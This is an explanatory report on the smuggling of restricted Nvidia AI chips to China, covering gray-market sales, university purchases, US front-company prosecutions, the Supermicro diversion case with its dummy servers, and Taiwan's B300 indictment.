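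Police have blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million ($43 million), alleging that Wei put about S$38 million ($29 million) of criminal proceeds toward it. Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting all the charges. Their lawyers said the authorities should take account of "regulatory flux" when judging transactions that had to comply with several countries' rules. By November 13, 2026, Singapore had charged five people and six companies, and the cases were pending.

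Little connects the prosecution with DeepSeek apart from the timing. Shanmugam said an anonymous tip had prompted the investigation and that the tip had not come from any foreign government. The police statements on the charges do not mention DeepSeek or identify China as a destination.

### How the H20 restriction changed demand

Chinese companies could legally buy the H20 until April 2025, when the US government began requiring a license for it. Shortly before that, IFP, an American think tank, reported that three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion. These orders would have more than doubled China's stock of the chip.

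The license requirement left Chinese buyers to choose among domestic chips, rented foreign chips and the gray market. It also removed the main reason to settle for an H20, since a buyer who had to use a smuggler anyway could ask for the B200, a Blackwell chip about 15 times as fast at arithmetic. Chinese distributors began selling B200s to data-center suppliers in May, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025).

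The restriction probably doesn't explain the whole surge. Nvidia had only recently begun shipping B200s in volume, so dealers could not have sold many of them earlier. At least one large seller also opened before April. Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall after Washington agreed in July to license the H20 again, but it is unclear whether demand recovered when Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

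### The $1 billion in sales

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that Chinese dealers had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the H20 restriction. Its reporters drew on dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. Dealers in Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces sold H100s, H200s and B200s, and the B200 was the most widely available. One distributor said there was "no shortage" of chips.

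Dealers usually sold B200s in ready-to-run units of eight for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan ($420,000 to $490,000), about 50% more than similar products cost in the United States. DIGITIMES reported that some dealers advertised on social media, including RedNote, and offered to test the equipment for buyers.

One of the largest sellers was Gate of the Era, a company with links to Shanghai. According to Fudzilla, it was founded in February 2025, two months before the H20 restriction. Epoch AI puts its sales during the three months at almost $400 million. At the reported prices, that would be about 800 to 950 servers, or 6,500 to 7,600 B200s.

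Contracts are better evidence than the shop counts of 2024 because they specify goods and prices. But a contract alone doesn't prove delivery, and adding up contracts from several dealers could count the same server twice if one dealer sold it to another. Some of the servers may also have come from the Supermicro shipments that American prosecutors later described in an indictment, so adding the $1 billion to the sums alleged in criminal cases could count those servers twice.

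Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion corresponds to about 24,000 chips with the combined computing power of 44,000 H100s. The 1.3 million H20s on order would have supplied the computing power of about 195,000 H100s. If both figures are roughly right, the gray market replaced less than a quarter of the H20s' computing power during the three months, and an even smaller share of the memory speed that makes the H20 useful for running models.

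For buyers who could find them, however, smuggled chips were better value than in 2024, because the B200 was so much faster than the H100 that computing power became cheaper despite a higher markup. In 2024, a server with eight H100s resold for about $400,000, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e), including the rest of the machine. Even at $490,000, a server with eight B200s cost about $27,000 per H100e.

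Nvidia told the Financial Times that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." The newspaper found no sign that Nvidia knew of the sales or was involved, and it did not suggest that Supermicro, Dell or Asus knew that dealers were selling their products in China. In October 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported the discovery of a newer Blackwell model, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket."

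### University purchases and trade records

Public records cover much smaller deals. The nonprofit C4ADS examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s from a company that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s to control a container terminal remotely.

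C4ADS used trade data from 2023 to 2025 to trace 50 shipments, together worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Their value was little more than 1% of what dealers sold in three months, according to the Financial Times.

Most of the difference comes from what the records cover. C4ADS counted only chips named in a document, and universities often bought chips as part of multimillion-dollar orders for many products. Unlike public institutions, private companies, which are probably the largest customers, don't have to publish their purchases. The trade count includes a shipment only if someone declared it and described the chip, so it misses chips hidden in suitcases or in boxes labeled as tea.

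Buyers purchased at least 56 chips, but any A100s and A800s among them may have entered China legally before the bans and been sold years later.

The purchases continued in 2026. Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s in October for about $61,500 each, at least twice the typical price of $25,000 to $30,000. The university conducts research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. The supplier was a little-known Chinese company, and the records contained little information about where the chips came from. They could have been smuggled, or another Chinese company could have imported them under license and resold them in breach of US rules.

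The A100 had become much cheaper. Wuhan University of Technology paid about $12,000 each for four, roughly half the resellers' price in summer 2024. H100 prices had not fallen. Shenzhen University paid about $36,000 each for three, while resellers had asked $32,400 for one in 2024. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that CNN separately found at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years.

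### Warranty, repair and support

Nvidia provides service and support only for authorized products, so a buyer of smuggled chips can't send a failed GPU back to the manufacturer or call its engineers when a cluster stops working. Nvidia argues that this makes building data centers with smuggled chips technically and financially inefficient, according to The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs*.

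GPUs in large clusters fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, the number DeepSeek reported using to train V3, would be interrupted about every three days. Engineers can fix many of these faults by restarting the machine, but some chips need repair or replacement.

Chinese businesses have taken over some of the servicing of banned GPUs. In 2023, sellers told buyers to expect no support, but by 2025 some dealers were advertising their own after-sales service. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) described independent shops that salvaged components from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modified them by hand. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing Nvidia's AI chips, and that one handled up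 to 500 a month. Repairs usually cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU, while a replacement B200 cost more than $50,000 on the gray market.

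## American front companies in court, 2025 and 2026

Some smugglers bought their chips inside the United States, where a sale from one American company to another needs no export license. Between August 2025 and October 2026, federal prosecutors announced five cases against small firms and brokers over restricted chips bought, or nearly bought, from American sellers for shipment to China. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in one of them. Information about the other four schemes comes from complaints and indictments. A sixth case, United States v. Liaw, involves people at Supermicro and much larger sums.

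| Front | Period | Chips or servers | False paperwork | Transit countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | October 2022 to July 2025 | GPUs worth tens of millions of dollars, including H100s | Freight companies named as recipients; a label hid the need for a license | Singapore, Malaysia |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | September 2023 to November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; 50 H200s and ten H100 supercomputers stopped | Fake contracts and destinations | Malaysia, Thailand |
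| Hao Global, Texas | October 2024 to May 2025 | H100s and H200s worth $160 million, exported or attempted | American and Thai users; GPUs declared as "adapters" | Singapore, Malaysia, allegedly Canada |
| Thai companies used by three brokers | May 2023 to 2024 | 750 servers worth $170 million, 600 of them restricted; none delivered | Certificates naming Thai buyers | Thailand (planned) |
| Earthmade Computer, California | 2023 to 2024 | Servers worth more than $300 million | False shipping papers | Malaysia, Singapore |

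### Hao Global's orders from Lenovo

Hao Global was a shell company in the Houston area. US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei told reporters it had "virtually no assets or resources," according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu nevertheless agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s through the company from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million. The Wire China, a business magazine, reconstructed the purchases from his plea agreement and other court papers.

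Two unnamed Chinese companies supplied the money through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan. More than $50 million of it originated in China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

Hsu placed the first order in October 2024. He paid $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs, and told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. If the boards were full, they held 480 H100s, which works out to $22,500 per GPU. In November a logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina and took them to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

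The false American user made the export look like what Lenovo later called "a standard U.S. domestic sale." Lenovo said Hsu had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and nothing in the court papers suggests the company took part in the scheme. Still, a company with almost no assets had bought nearly $11 million worth of some of the most tightly controlled computer parts in the world. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the 2023 smuggling forecast, told The Wire China that the question for Lenovo was whether it should have checked more carefully.

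The second customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company with ties to Shengda, a data-center logistics firm in Shenzhen. On January 15, 2025, Fortune Global sent Hsu's company $1.5 million, which he forwarded to Lenovo on January 17 as the deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. Exports to Thailand, unlike those to China, did not require a license.

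Hsu and Lenovo split the order into three transactions, starting with 32 baseboards. Hsu tried to export the baseboards through Atlanta in February, but BIS agents detained them. He kept buying, and moved the goods through warehouses around New York City instead.

The widely reported $160 million includes attempted exports as well as completed ones. The two orders total $66.4 million, and BIS agents said Hao Global's purchases came to "at least $60 million." Ganjei said the authorities had stopped about $100 million worth of GPUs from going overseas. By these figures, at most about $60 million worth left the country, or roughly 2,600 chips at the prices Hsu paid. The number could be far lower, because agents also seized some of what he had bought.

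### The relabeling and the $1 million payment

The account of what happened in the warehouses comes mainly from complaints against Fanyue Gong, the owner of a small technology company in Brooklyn, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of Asiacom, a Beijing data-center company. Both have pleaded not guilty, and Hsu's plea does not establish what happened there.

In the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong, BIS agent Christopher O'Neill alleged that "engineers" Gong hired, supposedly to test and inspect the goods, replaced Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN," which investigators believe is a fake company. Gong allegedly sent them warehouse addresses through an encrypted group chat with 20 to 30 members. One engineer told agents he had suspected that "it was not a good thing." The export filings then described the GPUs as "adapters," "adapter modules"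 or "contactor controllers." The Wire China reports that five of these shipments reached the warehouses and that investigators think the goods went to China through Canada.

On May 10, 2025, agents received information about pallets of GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. Fourteen pallets were there and 26 more were on the way. Two days later, an undercover agent went in and saw people relabeling GPUs. BIS then moved the goods to a government-controlled building. The intended recipients thought the undercover agent had stolen them.

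A person affiliated with Fortune Global offered the agent $1 million to get the chips back, on condition that someone could inspect them first. In the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Yuan, another BIS agent, Tyler Fox, alleged that Yuan helped arrange six inspectors, at least four of them his employees, and agreed to keep them from mentioning China. On May 27 the inspectors compared the relabeled boxes with photographs showing Nvidia labels. An affiliate then wired $1 million to a government account. When three semi-trucks came for the chips the next day, BIS detained the cargo.

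Fox also accused Yuan of helping to prepare a false story for BIS about who the customer was. For a separate batch of GPUs, Yuan allegedly told an employee not to attach fake labels because they might look suspicious. The employee removed Nvidia's labels and left the chips unlabeled.

President Trump's change of policy on the H200 complicated the prosecution of Gong and Yuan. Trump announced the change on December 8, 2025, the same day the Justice Department made the case public. In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to give the defense internal White House communications about the policy. He had indicated that he might dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). On June 15 Hoyt issued an order that withdrew the demand and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia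 Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

The new policy makes it harder to argue that H200s in China are inherently dangerous, but it would not have made these shipments legal. Exporters still need a license for the H200, and Fox wrote that neither Yuan nor the known co-conspirators had one or had applied for one.

### What the sellers checked

Three brokers made similar claims about Thailand to a more suspicious supplier. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, of Atlanta, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, supposedly for a Thai business. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes how the deal failed.

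In January 2024 English paid more than $20 million toward the order. He then asked the seller to add his two partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, to an email thread about a compliance review. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and replied that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. In February the chipmaker could not verify the Thai user. The sale never went through. In April English tried to buy 500 servers with a second Thai company, but that attempt also failed.

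The brokers had discussed their plans in writing. When English was asked for more detail about his company's customers and revenue, he replied, "I fake these weeks ago." When Kelly drafted a message that mentioned customers in China, Zheng told him to remove the reference to China. Zheng seemed unworried about the messages, writing that "no one can hold it as evidence."

CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* links the order to Supermicro servers and quotes an Nvidia spokesperson saying the complaint showed that "our due diligence process works well." The process did work in this case, but the brokers had introduced their Chinese partner to the seller by email. Hsu falsely told Lenovo that his chips were for an American user, and he received them. The Malaysian broker William, whose $120 million order The Information described in 2024, reportedly got past a visit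 by Nvidia staff.

Customer checks also do little if the seller is part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege in the Florida case. Janford Realtor, a Tampa company owned by Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors say that it bought GPUs for customers in China and that Brian Raymond supplied some of them through his Alabama electronics company. The indictment describes Raymond's company as a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs, according to Gerut's *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (2025). Corvex, an AI cloud company that was about to hire Raymond, withdrew its offer after the arrests and said it was not involved in the alleged conduct.

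Janford's completed exports were small. The 400 A100s would have cost around $4 million at the typical price of $10,000 each, close to the $3.89 million that the conspirators allegedly received from China. Law enforcement stopped the two later shipments.

The Lui case, which involves more than $300 million of servers, is the largest of the five by value. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the indictment on October 1, 2026, and named only Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California's San Gabriel Valley. He allegedly bought the servers and sent them to China without licenses in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026). If they were eight-H100 servers costing about $300,000 each, there were roughly 1,000 of them.

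Prosecutors say the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) traces one route from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and puts wire payments at $176 million. An FBI official went beyond the smuggling charge, saying that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government. That would make the case unusually serious, but the official's statement included no evidence and did not name a Chinese agency.

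### How investigators found the schemes

The California case against ALX Solutions involves a company that Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang founded shortly after the October 2022 controls and ran from El Monte. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes a December 2024 shipment and at least 20 earlier ones to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX received its payments from businesses in Hong Kong and mainland China, not from those freight companies. One Chinese company paid $1 million in January 2024. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, identified some of the chips as H100s.

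Agents searched the office in the summer of 2025 and seized the defendants' phones. They reportedly found messages about sending controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US law.

Tips were important in at least two cases. Nvidia and Supermicro alerted law enforcement to the $170 million order, according to The Daily Signal's account of the complaint. In the Houston case, BIS had already detained one of Hsu's shipments in Atlanta, but the large seizures came after a tip about the New Jersey warehouse three months later. Grunewald, who argued for paying whistleblowers, said someone had reported it "out of the goodness of their heart." Prosecutors have disclosed less about the other two investigations. The Janford announcement does not explain what led agents to the company, and an FBI official thanked private-sector partners for help in the Lui case without naming them.

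All five schemes had an American seller or exporter, which gave investigators people to interview, offices to search and records to demand. A broker who buys servers in Malaysia and sends them to Shenzhen leaves much less evidence that they can reach. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how common the American route is compared with buying abroad. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, was surprised that the Houston group had operated in the United States at all, because law enforcement is much more active there.

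The cases do not cover everyone involved. Two of the deliveries to the New Jersey warehouse came from a Massachusetts vendor rather than Hsu. The Wire China reports that the court documents point to other participants whom prosecutors have not charged.

The cases also lag well behind the market. Prosecutors charged the three brokers more than two years after their first order, and Lui about two years after his last alleged shipments. The chips prosecutors have named are A100s, H100s and H200s, but Chinese dealers were selling the newer B200 by May 2025.

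The sum of the announced values overstates what reached China. Dennis reaches $974 million for four cases, but more than half of that is the Supermicro case. The total also includes Hao Global chips that never left the United States, and for Janford it counts wire transfers instead of goods. Completed exports in the five cases here total roughly $400 million: more than $300 million for Lui, at most about $60 million for Hao Global, tens of millions for ALX and about $4 million for Janford. About three-quarters of that total depends on the allegations against Lui.

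### Penalties and profits

| Defendants | Charges | Maximum prison term | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang (ALX) | Violating the Export Control Reform Act | 20 years | Arrested August 2025; arraignment set for that September |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Jing Chen (Janford) | Export violations, smuggling, money laundering and conspiracy | 20 years per export or laundering count, 10 per smuggling count | Arrested November 2025 |
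| Hsu | Smuggling and unlawful export activities | 10 years | Pleaded guilty October 2025; sentencing set for February 18, 2026 |
| Gong | Conspiracy to smuggle | 10 years | Pleaded not guilty; trial delayed in June 2026 |
| Yuan | Conspiracy to violate export controls | 20 years | Pleaded not guilty; trial delayed in June 2026 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Conspiracy to smuggle and to violate export controls | 20 years for the export conspiracy | Arrested or surrendered March 2026 |
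| Lui | Three counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls | 20 years | Arrested October 2026 |

The maximum sentences are a poor guide to what a court will impose. Ho would receive 330 years only if a judge imposed the maximum term on every count and ordered the terms served consecutively. The Justice Department's announcements of the five cases do not report any sentences imposed. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, but it gives no prison terms and does not identify the case in which the ruling was made.

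Hsu paid about $22,500 for each H100 in his first order, and resellers in China had been asking $32,400 that summer. At those prices, the 480 chips would have sold for $15.6 million, $4.8 million more than they cost. The markup on all 7,000 chips would have been around $67 million before shipping and other expenses, shared between Hsu, the intermediaries and the sellers in China. In a draft message, Kelly promised potential partners "millions of dollars in profits per order."

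The Export Control Reform Act's maximum criminal fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with such sums. Other penalties can increase with the amount of money involved. Hao Global, which was convicted under different laws, faces a fine of up to twice the gross gain.

Losing the goods may be a stronger deterrent than either fine. If a smuggling group buys chips for $22,500 each and sells them for $32,400, having about 30% of them seized wipes out its profit, even if nobody goes to prison. Authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the Houston investigation, while Hao Global had bought at least $60 million worth of chips. Some of the seized property may have come from other suppliers, but the group as a whole probably lost money.

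The financial losses and the risk of prison often fall on different people. Chinese companies financed much of Hsu's buying and had the most money to lose when BIS took the chips, while Hsu, who lived in Texas, faced up to ten years in prison.

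## The Supermicro case and the Taiwan indictments

Hao Global had to deceive Lenovo to get its chips, but in United States v. Liaw, federal prosecutors allege that senior people at the manufacturer itself arranged the sales and hid the real buyers. In March 2026 they charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server maker Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom they call a "fixer." Sun has pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. In August, Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a separate case over Supermicro servers.

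### The route through Company-1

Liaw, who is 71, ran business development at Supermicro. He had resigned all his positions in 2018 after an internal investigation connected with the company's accounting problems, returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*. He also owned 2.6% of the company, so he stood to gain from higher sales.

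The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Brokers found customers in China. Liaw and Chang then told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers from Supermicro as if for the firm's own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics company there repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

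The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 GPUs, and neither Supermicro nor the defendants had a license to send them to China. Sales to genuine buyers in much of Southeast Asia did not require a license, so the paperwork for the first legs of the route could look ordinary. The defendants allegedly discussed quantities and Chinese delivery addresses with the brokers on encrypted messaging apps.

Prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1. Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identified it as OBON Corp., a Bangkok company important to Thailand's national AI effort. The same people said Alibaba was one of several end customers. Reuters (2026) could not immediately verify the report, and Quartz (2026) noted that US authorities had not publicly accused either company of wrongdoing. Alibaba said it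 had no business relationship with Supermicro, OBON or any broker mentioned in the indictment, and that it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. Outsiders cannot easily check that denial because the Justice Department's account refers to the main broker only as "Broker-1."

### What the $2.5 billion and the $510 million measure

Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers from Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, enough for tens of thousands of GPUs. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" of the servers went to China but give no total, though news reports often describe the full $2.5 billion worth as smuggled.

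The narrower $510 million figure is the minimum value of servers that Supermicro assembled in the United States and sold to Company-1, and that, according to prosecutors, were diverted to China over about three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. If the allegations are correct, the value of everything diverted is therefore between $510 million and roughly $2.5 billion.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 probably caused the rush, because it would have closed the license-free route through Southeast Asia from May 13. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw texted a Company-1 executive that January, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he promised to ship 512 B200s by February. BIS never enforced the rule, but the deadline had apparently already brought a large volume of shipments forward.

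Company-1's purchases had also grown fast. In fiscal 2024, which ended in June, it was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer and brought Supermicro $99.7 million in revenue. At least $2.4 billion of the $2.5 billion therefore came in the following 18 months.

In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the version of the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement issued in Washington, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers." That number is probably too low. Chinese dealers charged at most about $490,000 for a server with eight B200s in 2025. Even at that price, $510 million would buy more than 1,000 servers.

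### How the checks failed

Supermicro's controls seem to have flagged Company-1. As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say the defendants then got past each check.

The first was the requirement to identify the user. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records showing that Company-1 would keep the servers. Chang allegedly helped produce false data-center leases to explain where the company could run so many machines. He and Liaw also took steps to have the holds removed. Unlike Hsu, an outside customer who could only send Lenovo's compliance staff false answers, Liaw sat on the board of the company whose compliance staff were asking the questions.

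Supermicro started an audit of Company-1 in late 2024. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Supermicro employee, to carry it out, and worked with Company-1's executives to control what auditors could see.

The company planned a more rigorous audit for August 2025. Prosecutors say the servers had already gone to China by then, so the defendants filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas packed in Supermicro boxes. Sun estimated that the job would take about 100 people. He needed forklift operators, meals and a 20-person shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. The indictment alleges that Supermicro's compliance worker was off site during the audit, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense.

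Sun told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

This count is some of the best evidence that diversion went well beyond the $510 million. If all 2,107 units were replicas of servers that cost $300,000 each, the missing originals were worth about $630 million. But Gerut describes "hundreds" of dummies, while the Justice Department refers to "thousands," and some of the units in the warehouses may have been real.

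In December 2025 BIS sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, an on-site check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Before the visit, Sun and Broker-1 allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies and used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they moved between boxes and machines. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun then allegedly introduced himself to the officer as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions.

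Prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection but do not say whether the officer believed it. The indictment came three months later.

Both warehouse checks relied heavily on boxes, labels and serial numbers, which a smuggler could copy. Switching on a few machines would have exposed the replicas. The storage was also suspicious, because AI servers lose value quickly and a real data-center operator has little reason to leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth in boxes. The false leases may have been meant to make the storage look like an installation delay.

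### Supermicro's response

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company placed Liaw and Chang on leave in March and ended Sun's contract. Liaw resigned from the board the day after his arrest, and the share price fell 33% that day. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. Chief executive Charles Liang, who founded the company with Liaw and Sara Liu, told stakeholders that he was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the men had deceived the company too.

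Two independent Supermicro directors, Scott Angel and Tally Liu, opened an investigation. They hired the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which brought in the consulting firm AlixPartners for forensic accounting. Both firms report directly to the two directors, according to Fortune (2026). The investigation covers the conduct in the indictment and the company's wider trade-compliance program.

The company announced in August that it had dismissed several employees after an internal investigation, and said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. That statement does not cover Liaw, who was a senior leader until March.

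The indictment partly supports Supermicro's claim to be a victim. Dummy servers would have been unnecessary if the whole company had been part of the scheme, and the compliance team tried to stop some shipments. Yet Supermicro received the revenue, and a board member and a general manager allegedly organized the sales as part of their work. According to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, one would normally expect a charge against the company in such a case. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had publicly criticized Supermicro's compliance program and called on the company to improve it.

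In 2006, Supermicro pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran. The equipment had gone through a distributor in Dubai between 2001 and 2003. The company paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements to three agencies and set up an export-control program. Prosecutors did not charge Liaw or the other founders, so the case is not evidence against him, but it does mean the company had known for two decades how a buyer in one country can hide a customer in another.

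### Sun's plea and Liaw's trial

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, under a deal with prosecutors. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story, lists four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods from the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. The March indictment contained the first three. According to the story, the conspiracy began around October 2023, the month BIS widened the chip controls.

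Sun's guilty plea is the strongest evidence so far that the scheme existed. A conspiracy requires at least two people, so Sun has admitted that he did not act alone. His plea does not prove that Liaw conspired with him or show how many servers reached China.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. That is well after Liaw's trial date. Courts often schedule sentencing this way when a defendant has agreed to testify, but Constantin mentions no such agreement.

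Liaw is free on a $5 million bond. His trial was due to begin in November 2026. Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reports that the court postponed it until March 2027 when the defense revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, which could matter to his case. On December 8, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced a superseding indictment that added Shuwei "Sam" Shao as a defendant alongside Liaw and Chang.

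Much of the trial will probably concern what Liaw knew, because prosecutors have to prove he acted willfully. They have several messages that suggest he understood the risk. In March 2025 a Company-1 executive sent him a news article about people accused of routing Nvidia chips to China and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." Liaw tried to reassure the executive and went on asking about orders. That August a broker sent him a Justice Department press release about new smuggling arrests. He answered with sobbing-face emojis and allegedly kept working with Chang and Sun.

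None of these messages is conclusive alone. An innocent sales executive might also worry about smuggling cases, or celebrate when a large customer passes an audit. Messages about delivery addresses in China would be much harder to explain innocently if prosecutors can show that Liaw took part in them. Sun could also be an important witness because he reported the audit result to Liaw.

### The Keelung indictment

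On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip than the B200. Eight of them, including one employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two employees of Supermicro's, face charges over the exports. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), summarizing the Financial Times, calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports.

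The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server trading firm. Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary sold B300 servers only to approved buyers that signed an agreement not to re-export them to places such as China. Flying Tiger allegedly obtained approval and said it would install all 130 servers in Taiwan. It placed the order through Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

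An order that large should have triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia and Supermicro staff, since the threshold was only about eight servers. Prosecutors say the defendants forged documents to show that the servers were in a Taiwanese data center. They also allege that the Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang like the Supermicro defendant in New York, was the "key figure" responsible for releasing the GPUs. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that some defendants created fake websites and set up a company in Japan to move part of the order.

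| Route | Servers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 | Reached China |
| Directly from Taiwan | 16 | Reached China |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 | Reached China |
| Declared for Japan | 56 | Taiwanese customs stopped them |

The 74 servers that reached China held eight GPUs each, or 592 B300s in total. That makes the case far smaller than the New York one, but the alleged profit was large. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* reports that prosecutors estimated it at more than $21.2 million, or about $286,000 per server. Dealers who sold B200 servers in China in 2025 marked them up by roughly $140,000 to $160,000 each. Either the B300 was much scarcer, or prosecutors counted the profits of several middlemen together.

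Customs officers stopped the 56 remaining servers after noticing irregularities. The officers had no stake in the sale, unlike the employees who allegedly helped get the order approved. If the allegations are true, the Nvidia and Supermicro approval system failed, as the audits of Company-1 did, because people who were supposed to enforce the rules, or who could influence those who did, wanted the deal to go ahead.

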